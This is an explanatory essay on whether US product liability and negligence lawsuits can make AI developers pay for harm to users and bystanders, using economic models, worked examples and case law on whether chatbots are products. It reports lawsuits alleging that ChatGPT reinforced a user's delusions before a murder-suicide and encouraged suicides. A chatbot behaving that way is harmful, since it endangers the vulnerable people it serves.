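# Product liability and AI safety: whether lawsuits by users and bystanders can make developers bear the cost of the harm they cause

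## How an injury becomes a cost to an AI developer

An AI developer pays the whole cost of making its models safe but only part of the cost when they turn out to be unsafe, because much of the harm falls on users and on people who never chose to use them. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Weil, a law professor, gives the example of OpenAI selling a product to a customer at a price that doesn't reflect the risk to anyone else. The product's private cost, which is what its maker spends, is then lower than its social cost, which is the total cost to everyone.

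Lawsuits can narrow the gap between the harm an AI system causes and the cost its developer bears. In theory, if courts make a developer pay for that harm, it has the same reason to reduce the harm as to reduce its electricity bill. In practice, the injured person has to find a lawyer, go to court and usually negotiate before the developer pays, and the claim can end without payment at any of these stages.

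Lawsuits might encourage safety effort, which is whatever a developer gives up, in money, time or lost sales, to make harm from its system less likely. This includes training a model to behave as its makers intend (alignment training), testing it before release, adding safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, and monitoring it after release. It also includes postponing a launch, and a three-month delay may well cost more than all the rest.

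A company that cared only about profit would stop spending on safety once an extra dollar no longer brought back at least a dollar in sales or avoided losses. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why an AI company may reach that point too soon. Buyers cannot judge how risky a model is, just as they cannot evaluate aviation software, so they will not pay extra for a safer one. People other than the buyer bear much of the harm. For example, a biased program for assessing defendants before trial hurts the accused rather than the court that bought it. And where the largest reward goes to whoever comes first, time spent on safety gives a rival a chance to get ahead, and so a reason to cut its own safety work.

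Nobody knows how large the shortfall in safety spending is. Askell and colleagues doubt that companies care only about profit, and they concede that coming first may bring little advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) inferred underinvestment from economic principles and studies of other fields because direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, which lose money from everyday errors. The provider may spend too little on safety because it has to bargain over its fee and so collects only part of what a safer model is worth to its customers. The competing businesses, however, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The analysis leaves out catastrophes and counts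 other accidents only as lost reputation or regulatory penalties, so it excludes an injury to a stranger that costs the businesses nothing.

### Torts, negligence and defective products

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy, usually a payment from the wrongdoer to the victim. Scratching someone's car with a key is a tort. The victim, rather than the state, brings the case.

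Negligence law governs most accident cases, and it makes defendants liable only if they took less than reasonable care. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts tend to apply this test narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether he needed such a large car. Economists distinguish how much of a risky activity someone does, which they call the activity level, from how carefully he does it. For an AI developer, deciding to train or release a model at all is like the driver's decision to make the trip, and Weil expects that negligence courts would not examine it.

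Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful. For example, someone whose pet tiger injures a neighbour is liable even if he kept it in a good cage. American courts also apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry large risks even when done carefully. Weil would like courts to include building the most advanced AI systems among these activities.

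Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, such as a kettle whose handle comes off and scalds the cook. The law knows three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, as when this one kettle left the factory with a loose rivet.
- A design defect is a flaw in the intended design itself, as when every kettle of the model has too weak a handle and the maker could have fitted a stronger one at reasonable cost.
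- A failure to warn is the omission of reasonable instructions or warnings, as when the handle holds only if the kettle is half full and nobody told the buyer.

Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, the maker is liable "even though all possible care was exercised". Liability for defective designs or warnings depends on what would have been reasonable, which makes it close to negligence. In design cases, many courts require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer and affordable one that the maker could have used. Complaints against AI developers mostly concern design, since every user of a model version gets the same flaw. Whether a chatbot is a product is disputed.

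### Who sues, and whom

Three sorts of plaintiff can come forward, and the developer stands in a different relation to each.

A user deals with the developer directly, accepts its terms of service, and can switch to a competitor. If many users switch, the developer can lose money sooner than it would through a lawsuit. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, a 2010 article sceptical of such liability, Polinsky and Shavell note that the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982. They add that buyers react much less when harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product.

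The deployer is a business that uses the model in its own service. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The deployer can bargain with the developer over price and who bears which loss, and if it has lost only money, American courts generally hold it to its contract. The contract does not help anyone outside it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts allocate losses between the deployer and the provider of the model, but not to the person harmed.

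The bystander was neither a user nor a customer, so he cannot threaten to stop buying and has no contract to rely on. Polinsky and Shavell think product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold goods, but they find the case for liability to strangers stronger because market forces do not penalise a firm for hurting people who were never its customers.

One event can lead to lawsuits over harm to both a user and a bystander. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which, according to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his death, and the executor of his mother's estate sued in a California state court over hers.

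An injured person may be able to sue several companies, such as one that builds a model, another that adapts it to a particular task (fine-tuning) and a third that sells the result. In states with joint and several liability, the person can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares from them. Elsewhere, each company pays only its own share. The choice of rule matters for safety because a company that never pays has little reason to fix the part of the system that only it can fix.

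### What a lawsuit costs, with or without a verdict

An American suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts, the legal grounds and what the plaintiff wants. One complaint can combine several grounds. The parents of Wan Bowen, who had epilepsy and died after tapering off her medicine, accuse OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. A complaint can also ask for more than money. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents want ChatGPT closed to children until someone independent has verified its safety. No court has accepted these allegations, but the developer must already hire lawyers, preserve its records and deal with bad publicity. Polinsky and Shavell count this publicity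 among the ways in which suits improve safety, since it can alert buyers and regulators. But publicity can also hurt a company before the cause of an accident is known. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves, and a government study later attributed the accelerations to driver error.

Next the developer usually files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early, most often because the plaintiff would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. Winning this motion is the cheapest way for the developer to end the case. In the Soelberg case, OpenAI sought dismissal on procedural grounds, arguing that the two estates should not pursue the same defendants in two courts. The judge denied the motion in April 2026, holding that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same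 question as whether it encouraged self-harm. He did not rule on the merits.

A developer that loses the motion files an answer to the allegations. OpenAI replied to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, that he had misused the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Then comes discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. For an AI developer, this may mean handing over test results, messages about launch dates, and records of safeguards that engineers proposed and managers turned down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, in part because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. A plaintiff can hope to get that information in discovery. Discovery is also commonly the most expensive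 stage before trial, because of lawyers' fees and the time engineers spend explaining the documents. Judges can keep sensitive material confidential, but whatever becomes public may help the next plaintiff.

After discovery, the developer can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If the judge refuses, both sides have a strong reason to settle. For example, if both expect a 30% chance of a $10 million verdict, the claim is worth $3 million on average. If a trial would cost each side another $1 million, the developer is better off paying anything up to $4 million, and the plaintiff is better off accepting anything above $2 million. They will probably settle between those amounts, and the developer will have paid for a harm that no court found it responsible for. If the settlement is confidential, other developers learn little from it.

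In the few cases that go to trial, the judge decides questions of law, such as whether the developer owed the plaintiff a duty of care. The jury decides questions of fact, such as whether the developer breached that duty, and sets the damages. Compensatory damages are meant to cover the plaintiff's losses, including medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. The jury may add punitive damages to punish and deter, but the judge allows this only where there is evidence of malice or recklessness. The Constitution limits how far punitive damages may exceed the compensatory award.

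Each side ordinarily pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so a developer that won every case would still have large legal bills. Polinsky and Shavell collected estimates of how much of the money spent on tort cases reaches the injured. One nationwide survey found that they receive 46 cents of every dollar defendants pay, and two estimates for asbestos cases were 37 and 42 cents. Beech Aircraft, a maker of small planes, spent $18 million on insuring and defending product claims between 1971 and 1976, of which about $3 million went to claimants. The estimates are old and describe whole systems or industries, not the separate stages of a suit, but they suggest that for each dollar a victim receives, roughly another dollar goes to lawyers and administrators.

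This overhead can push prices too high. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a widget costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, so it ought to sell for $11. Legal costs of 40 cents on each side raise its effective price to $11.80, so a buyer who values it at $11.50 doesn't buy it, even though society would have gained from the sale.

### When the payment equals the harm

For a lawsuit to charge the developer the right amount, five conditions must hold together.

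1. **The victim sues.** He has to know that an AI system hurt him, and the loss has to be large enough to interest a lawyer. Nobody in particular can sue over a general loss of trust in what appears online, and future generations cannot sue at all.
2. **The law recognises the claim.** Weil gives the case of a developer that publishes its model's details and so drives its rivals to release their own products carelessly. If a rival's system then injures someone, a suit against the first developer would not be plausible.
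3. **The plaintiff can prove fault or defect, and cause.** The cause must also be proximate, meaning close enough to the harm, in the law's view, to justify liability. If a developer carries out all the standard tests and a criminal still gets round the safeguards to run a huge fraud, Weil thinks a negligence claim unlikely to succeed, even if the engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.
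4. **Damages equal the harm.** For deaths they tend to fall short, as Weil told AXRP, because tort awards leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.
5. **The defendant can pay.** A company that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof. Weil put the ceiling of existing insurance policies at about $10 billion, and once a possible disaster exceeds what a company owns and has insured, making it worse costs the company nothing more.

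Under-enforcement is the shortfall in what developers pay because not every victim sues, proves the case and collects. The fractions that remain after each step multiply, so moderate losses at each step produce a large shortfall. Suppose an injury does $1 million of harm, half of such victims sue, courts recognise four in five of the claims, half of the remaining plaintiffs prove their case, and awards cover 90% of the loss, which the company pays in full. These figures are invented, but none is outlandish. On average the developer pays 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 of the harm, or $180,000.

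*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses ϑ for the fraction of the social cost of AI failures that a deployer takes into account. It equals one for a planner acting for society as a whole, and falls toward zero where liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or harm is diffuse and delayed. The same measure can be applied to a developer, and in the example lawsuits alone would put it at 0.18. Defence costs and lost sales would add to the developer's bill, but they depend on the length of the case and the amount of press coverage, and only loosely on how badly anyone was hurt. Without them, a precaution certain to prevent the injury would be worth buying for the developer at $170,000 but not at $200,000, while for society it would be worth buying even at $900,000.

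## How much safety each liability rule buys

A developer that pays for only a fraction of the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. If every victim sued and collected in full, the amount of safety would depend on the legal rule. Economists compare the rules with a standard model that goes back to the law professor Guido Calabresi. Polinsky and Shavell cite his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) as a prominent early example of the approach. Calabresi proposed that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On that view, a company can spend too much on safety as well as too little.

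### The cheapest mix of precaution and harm

Let x stand for the developer's safety spending and H(x) for the expected harm at that level of spending. Expected harm is the size of each possible accident multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 billion accident counts as $10 million. The social aim is to make x + H(x) as small as possible. Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars:

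| Safety spending, x | Expected harm, H(x) | Total, x + H(x) | Harm avoided by the last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 25 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| 40 | 12 | 52 | 8 |

The total is lowest when the developer spends $30 million. Raising spending from $20 million to $30 million avoids $15 million of harm, but the next $10 million avoids only $8 million. If the developer could adjust its spending dollar by dollar, it should stop where the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected harm, or where H′(x) = −1. This rule works only if each additional dollar avoids less harm than the one before, as in the table.

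At the best level of spending, $30 million, $20 million of expected harm remains. This calculation ignores who pays for the safety and who gets hurt. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), which set out the modern version of the model, also leaves out the cost of running the courts, people's dislike of risk, and the distribution of wealth. Someone who thinks a dollar of harm to a stranger should count for more than a dollar of cost to shareholders will want the developer to spend more than $30 million.

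American judges use a similar test from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 two men from a tug in New York harbour retied a row of barges badly, and the row drifted off. One barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the man in charge of her had left 21 hours before the row broke away, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break loose, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

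Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that crews were constantly moving barges in and out of a crowded wartime harbour, and that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours in daylight. He was applying the formula to the victim, the company that had lost the barge and was claiming damages. Because of its own carelessness, the company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

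Economists apply Hand's test to one precaution at a time. A developer that has spent $20 million on safety is negligent if it stops there, because the next $10 million would avoid $15 million of harm. Once it has spent $30 million, it is no longer negligent, because another $10 million would avoid only $8 million of harm. If a court instead compared a whole $40 million budget with the $88 million of harm that budget avoids, it would require the developer to spend the last $10 million even though doing so avoids only $8 million of harm.

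### Safety without lawsuits

Even if no court ever awarded damages, a developer could lose money by selling an unsafe model, because users who knew the risk would pay less for it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 guard for a chainsaw that reduces accident losses by $100. A buyer who knows this will pay $25 more, so the manufacturer fits the guard without legal pressure. In *Products Liability*, a survey of the economic literature, Geistfeld (1997) defines the "full price" of a product as its purchase price plus the buyer's expected injury costs. Informed buyers choose the product with the lowest full price, so safety is the same whether the law leaves the loss with the buyer or puts it on the seller.

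The same result holds for a monopolist. It can charge more than a competitive company, but each dollar it cuts from a well-chosen safety budget lowers the price informed buyers will pay by more than a dollar, so it earns more by selling a safe product at a high price.

Suppose that in the example half the harm falls on users who know the risk exactly and half on bystanders. The developer bears its own spending and the discount that users demand, which equals half of H(x). It spends $20 million on safety, because raising that to $30 million would cost another $10 million and reduce the discount by only $7.5 million. If the users see no risk, they demand no discount and the developer spends nothing on safety.

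Real users are somewhere between these cases. They may know how risky chatbots are in general without knowing which company's is the safest, and Shavell shows that this general knowledge is not enough to make sellers take care. In his example, diners know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell one restaurant's kitchen from another's. A restaurant that pays for a cleaner kitchen can't charge more for its meals, so every kitchen stays dirty. Buyers also learn little about such risks from experience. Geistfeld points out that if a dangerous version of a product doubles the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a consumer may need a very long time to notice the difference from his own accidents.

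Insurance further weakens market pressure for safety. If a buyer's health insurance covers an injury in full, and his premium doesn't depend on what he buys, he has no financial reason to pay for a safer product even if he knows all the risks. Few policies cover everything, so insurance usually reduces this incentive without removing it.

Geistfeld reports that two legal scholars, Schwartz and Latin, read the psychological research and disagreed about whether buyers tend to overestimate or underestimate the dangers of products. Both agreed that people overestimate dangers that someone has drawn to their attention. Geistfeld finds Latin's view, that buyers tend to underestimate danger, more persuasive because most product injuries are too rare for buyers to think about. By this reasoning, a user might overestimate the chance that a chatbot will lead him to suicide, because newspapers cover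 such cases, and underestimate the chance that it will get a drug dose slightly wrong.

A safe company could tell buyers that it is safe, but few do. One explanation is that any talk of accidents frightens buyers. A company could also promise to pay for all the harm its product does to customers, which only a safe company could afford to do at a low price. Customers would then not need to understand the risk. Such a promise amounts to strict liability by contract, but it would not help bystanders.

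### Strict liability and negligence lead to the same spending

The next table gives the developer's own cost, in millions of dollars, under four arrangements. The developer chooses the lowest figure in each column, shown in bold.

| Safety spending | No liability, users see no risk | No liability, informed users suffer half the harm | Strict liability | Negligence, standard set at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
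| 0 | **0** | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 20 | **37.5** | 55 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | **50** | **30** |
| 40 | 40 | 46 | 52 | 40 |

Under strict liability the developer pays for its safety work and for all the harm, so its costs equal society's and it spends 30 on safety. Under negligence it pays for the harm only if it has spent less than the standard. Spending 20 would cost it 55 including damages, while spending 30 meets the standard and costs only 30, so it again spends 30.

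Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm, and the developer, which knows its own model best, works out how much safety is worth paying for. Under negligence the court has to work out the right standard itself, and the developer will follow that standard even if it is wrong. If the standard is 20, the developer spends 20. If it is 40, the developer spends 40, because the cheapest way to fall short is to spend 30 and pay 20 in damages, for a total of 50.

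Under-enforcement weakens negligence less than strict liability. If victims collected only half their losses, a developer would cut its safety spending to 20 under strict liability but would still spend 30 under negligence, because spending less would cost it at least 37.5. If victims collected only 18%, as in the previous section's example, it would spend nothing under either rule. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists the chance that injurers escape suit or cannot pay as one of four factors that should determine the choice between lawsuits and regulation.

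### Who bears the harm that remains

The important difference between the rules is that strict liability makes the developer pay for the $20 million of harm that remains when it has done everything it should, while negligence leaves the victims to pay.

The liability rule also affects whether the developer releases the model. Suppose that all the victims are bystanders and that the model would bring in $40 million before safety spending, which is also its whole value to society. Under negligence, the developer spends $30 million on safety and keeps $10 million, so it releases the model. The bystanders then suffer $20 million of harm, which leaves society $10 million worse off than without the release. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm as well as for safety, a total of $50 million, so it would not release the model.

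Shavell makes the same point about careful drivers, who will go for a drive "on a mere whim" because they never pay for the pedestrians they hit. For companies, the effect works through prices. Taxi firms that take due care have no liability costs, and competition holds their fares down to the cost of providing the ride. The fares don't include the cost of pedestrians' injuries, so passengers take too many taxis.

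The same would hold for a company that sells access to an AI model. Suppose each customer costs it $100 in computing and $30 in safety work, and each customer's use causes $20 of expected harm to strangers. In a competitive market, the price is $130 under negligence and $150 under strict liability. A customer who values the service at $140 buys it only under negligence, and his purchase costs society $10 more than it is worth to him.

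For an AI developer, activity includes training another model, serving more users, running more copies and connecting agents to more outside systems. A precaution that works well for each conversation can still leave a great deal of harm across a billion conversations. The line between care and activity depends partly on what courts choose to examine. If juries began to ask whether a reasonable developer would have released a particular model at all, release would be judged as a matter of care, and negligence would cover part of what only strict liability covers now.

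Judges have mostly refused to extend strict liability to common activities. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) criticises this refusal. When a dangerous activity is common, as driving is, there is more of it to discourage, yet courts treat its being common as a reason to apply negligence instead. Training the most advanced AI models is still uncommon, since only a few companies do it, but using them is already common. A plaintiff who asks for strict liability would therefore do better to base the claim on the training than on the use.

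Strict liability can make victims careless. A user who will be compensated in full whatever he does has no financial reason to check a chatbot's tax advice before filing. The danger is smaller with bodily injury, because few people will risk being hurt to collect damages. Courts can deal with carelessness through a defence of contributory negligence, which denies damages to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. Many American states now reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's fault instead.

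Even with a defence of contributory negligence, strict liability doesn't lead the victim to limit his own activity. In Shavell's example, pedestrians who know that drivers will pay cross the road carefully but walk too many miles. Under negligence, pedestrians walk the right amount but drivers drive too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both right. Each party must bear the whole loss to choose the right mileage, but these rules can only divide a single loss between them. The better rule is the one that restrains the party whose activity matters more.

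The case for strict liability is stronger for injuries to bystanders than for injuries to users. A person can hardly protect himself from voice-cloning fraudsters by talking less, while the developer can decide what to release and to whom. But a lawyer who files a brief full of cases invented by a chatbot could have checked them with less effort than any developer would have needed to prevent them, and he also decides how often to use the chatbot.

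### Customers and strangers

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference between customers and strangers with a pizza parlour. It loses business if its pizzas give customers food poisoning, but people go on ordering if its delivery vans knock down pedestrians. Polinsky and Shavell also mention the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. This is weak evidence, since an oil company's revenue also moves with the price of oil, but the spill did not drive away enough customers to cause a visible drop in revenue.

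Price matters as well as care. A diner who knows that a restaurant's food is risky eats there less often, even without a surcharge. But a customer who knows that its delivery vans endanger other people has no selfish reason to order less, so he will take the accidents into account only if the price includes their cost. In the example of the $130 service, a well-informed customer who expected to suffer the $20 of harm himself would mentally add it to the price and make the right decision under negligence, but a customer whose use harmed somebody else would not.

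Strict liability corrects for customers' misjudgments of risk, because the price includes the expected harm and customers know they will be compensated. Shavell notes an exception for fatal risks, since money can't compensate a dead customer, so someone who underestimates a risk of death will still take too much of it. The suits against OpenAI over users' suicides fall within this exception.

Polinsky and Shavell have doubts about product liability for widely sold goods because journalists and regulators watch such goods closely and large companies have sales to lose. By that reasoning, lawsuits by users would be less necessary for ChatGPT than for a little-known legal or medical chatbot. But the harm that a chatbot does to a user's state of mind over several months can be rare, slow and hard to trace, and buyers tend to miss harm of that kind. The press reported the suicides largely because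 the families had sued. The argument therefore fits a visible failure, such as a chatbot that insults its users, much better than a slow one.

A business customer may have a financial reason to care about harm to strangers. If courts hold a hospital liable when its AI system misdiagnoses a patient, the hospital has a reason to pay more for a more accurate model. The hospital's liability then affects the price the developer can charge, even though the patient has never dealt with the developer.

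### Where the simple model misses AI

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that the textbook results assume that everyone is rational and perfectly informed, that there are no market failures, and that the courts work as the law intends. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that frontier AI departs from these conditions in several ways. Four of these departures affect the comparison between strict liability and negligence.

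**The developer doesn't know the standard.** Shavell assumes that courts judge due care without error. No one knows yet how much testing a court will expect of an AI developer, and Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in the 1980s that such uncertainty can raise or lower spending on safety. Suppose the developer in the example might win or lose a negligence suit after an accident, and is less likely to lose the more it spends. The figures are again in millions of dollars.

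| Safety spending | Chance of liability, unpredictable courts | Developer's cost | Chance of liability, fairly predictable courts | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60 | 100% | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 40 | 100% | 70 |
| 20 | 40% | **34** | 90% | 51.5 |
| 30 | 30% | 36 | 60% | 42 |
| 40 | 20% | 42.4 | 10% | **41.2** |

Unpredictable courts often clear careless developers and sometimes hold careful ones liable. The developer then spends $20 million on safety, because it expects to pay for only part of the harm and another $10 million would barely improve its chances in court. When courts are fairly predictable, it spends $40 million, which is more than the best amount. The last $10 million prevents only $8 million of harm, but it cuts the developer's chance of having to pay from 60% to 10%.

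AI cases probably resemble the first pair of columns for now, since juries have no settled practice to compare a developer's conduct with. As industry standards develop, courts should become more predictable, and developers may then start spending money on tests and paperwork to influence juries. Strict liability avoids both errors, because the developer pays for the harm however careful the jury thinks it was.

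**The developer doesn't earn all the benefits.** The case for strict liability assumed that the developer earns the full value of its model. Suppose the model is worth $70 million to society but the developer can collect only $40 million, and the best safety spending is still $30 million, which leaves $20 million of harm. Society would gain $20 million from the release. Under strict liability, the developer would face $50 million in costs against $40 million in income, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would release the model because it would pay only the $30 million for safety.

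Users of an AI product may gain far more than they pay for it, which is a serious argument against strict liability, because the developer would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. But negligence is an odd way to reward a useful product. It spares a developer who takes reasonable care the cost of the harm that remains, so the most dangerous products get the largest reward. A subsidy or a tax credit could go to the useful products instead.

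**Rivals can copy safety research.** Trout argues that developers do too little safety research partly because it has large upfront costs and some of its benefits spill over to other companies. Suppose a new method of catching dangerous requests costs $30 million to develop and would avoid $12 million of expected harm at each of five companies, or $60 million in total. Under strict liability, each company would save only $12 million, so none would spend $30 million alone, and each would rather wait and copy. Liability still helps somewhat, because it gives all five a reason to contribute $6 million each to a joint project. Without liability, they would have little reason even to copy the method.

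Trout suggests that an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would also damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused it would bear only part of the loss, and careful rivals would be hurt by an accident they could not have prevented.

**A later launch loses sales.** Trout also describes a race for market share that AI companies may see as a matter of survival. Suppose raising safety spending from $20 million to $30 million delays the launch, and the developer loses $10 million in sales to a rival whose product is equally good. The extra step now costs the developer $20 million, counting the lost sales, and saves it $15 million in damages, so it stops at $20 million of safety spending even under perfect strict liability. Society loses nothing from the lost sales, because the customers buy from the rival instead. No company would lose sales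 if they all took the extra step, but none can count on the others to do so.

Negligence works better here, provided that the standard is clear. Meeting the standard would cost the developer $40 million, including $30 million spent on safety and $10 million in lost sales. Spending only $20 million on safety and paying the damages would cost it $55 million. It would choose the lower spending only if the delay cost it more than $25 million in sales. But a defendant will argue to the jury that the delay was a burden, and a court that counted lost sales as part of B, the burden of precaution in the Hand formula, would lower the standard just when competition was strongest.

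Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A founder who underestimates his model's harm by half makes the same choices as one who expects to pay for half of it. In the example, he would spend 20 under strict liability and 30 under a clear negligence standard.

### What happens when the provider shares the bill

These examples involve a single developer. Tsoy's model adds bargaining between one provider and several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits all the businesses. Each business then negotiates its fee, decides how much further training to do for its own purposes, and chooses how much to sell. The chance of an accident falls quickly with the first safety data and more slowly later, much like H(x) in the example.

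The model assumes that the businesses are alike, that accidents rise in proportion to use, and that AI does not let any of them drive the others out of the market. It contains no data on real companies, so it is useful for showing the direction of the incentives.

The shortfall in the provider's safety spending depends on its bargaining power. If the businesses pay a flat subscription, the provider collects a share of their benefit equal to its bargaining power. With half the bargaining power, and under one plausible setting of the formula, it gathers a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole.

 

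As long as the businesses do some training themselves, they make up for what the provider leaves out, so the finished service is as safe as it would be if the provider did slightly more, but it costs more. If the businesses add no training, the provider's choice determines how safe the service is.

The businesses spend more on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole because each pays for its own accidents, and a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Where strangers bear the losses and the first company to launch wins the customers, competition pushes safety spending down instead.

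In Tsoy's basic model, only the businesses pay for accidents. In an extension, the provider is liable too. If the law only moves part of the existing bill from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fee by enough to cover its share, and safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same. This resembles Shavell's finding that the liability rule doesn't matter between a seller and fully informed customers. Both results depend on the parties knowing the risks and being able to bargain.

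If the law instead adds liability for harm that nobody paid for before, spending on safety training could rise or fall. Training becomes more valuable because the accidents it prevents would now cost the companies more. But the companies' profits fall, they sell less, and each dollar of training is spread over less business. Spending rises when training can prevent most of the harm and falls when it cannot. A fall would not necessarily be bad, since the companies would also run the model less and so hurt fewer people.

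Tsoy mentions an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), with one provider and one business, in which weak safety regulation makes the product less safe. His model doesn't produce that result, and he attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of safety costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. Because there are so few formal models of AI markets, a conclusion that depends on such modeling choices is a poor basis for a statute.

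Another extension counts the harm to consumers that no company pays for. Counting it doesn't always raise the best level of safety spending. A safer model is cheaper for businesses to use, so they sell more, and every sale carries some harm that training can't remove. If that remaining harm is large, the extra sales can do more damage than the extra training prevents. Strict liability would address this by adding the remaining harm to the price of each sale, while under negligence a careful company could go on selling without paying for it.

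## Whether an AI system counts as a product

Apart from a few special activities, American courts impose strict liability mainly on companies that make or sell products. Plumbers and lawyers sell services, so they are liable only if they were careless. Authors are hardly ever liable for the ideas in their books.

A chatbot resembles a product, a service and a publication. The developer offers the same model to millions of people, as a manufacturer does with its goods, but runs it on its own computers and charges a monthly fee, as a service would. The user receives mostly words. European lawmakers classified software as a product in 2024, and bills in Congress would do the same for AI systems, but for now American judges decide the question case by case.

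### The definition and what depends on it

The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as buildings and electricity, also count when the way people distribute and use them is sufficiently similar to the way they distribute and use tangible goods. Because the definition can cover electricity, which is intangible, a court applying it cannot reject a claim about software merely because software is intangible. The court has to compare how people get and use software with how they get and use goods.

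Some states have no such definition. Florida's Supreme Court follows the older *Restatement (Second)*, which only gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that when Florida courts decide whether something new is a product, they look at the purpose of strict liability and at what other states have done. The usual reasons for strict liability are that the maker is in the best position to prevent defects and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers through the price. Both reasons apply to a company that sells one model to millions of users.

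If a court treats an AI system as a product, the plaintiff can claim strict liability, but his claim will usually concern the model's design, where the test in many states is close to negligence. Still, in California and some other states he can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, even if its maker was careful. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Adam Raine's parents rely on this test against OpenAI. Strict liability also extends along the chain of sale, so a business that sells a chatbot built on another company's model could be liable for a flaw it knew nothing about. Florida has applied strict liability to foreseeable bystanders since 1976, so an injured stranger there need not persuade a judge that the maker owed him a duty of care.

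### Books, charts and apps

The leading American case on whether words can be products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia, and they sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not. It feared that strict liability would make authors afraid to publish. It also rejected the negligence claim, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

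In *Winter*, the court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, but it made an exception for aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. The judges added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. Either side could cite *Winter* if a chatbot wrongly told a user that a mushroom he had photographed was safe to eat. The answer resembles a line from the encyclopedia, but the user relies on it as he would on an instrument, and no author wrote it.

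Plaintiffs who blamed games and films for violence have lost for the same reason. In the cases Conway cited, the harm came from the ideas in a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing, in *Dungeons and Dragons*, and in games, films and web pages that had allegedly led a customer to kill.

Claims about how an app works have done better. A person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, alleging that a defect in its app had distracted the driver. Lyft argued that the app was not a product, but a Florida trial court disagreed in 2022 because the complaint concerned the app's defect and not any idea or expression in it.

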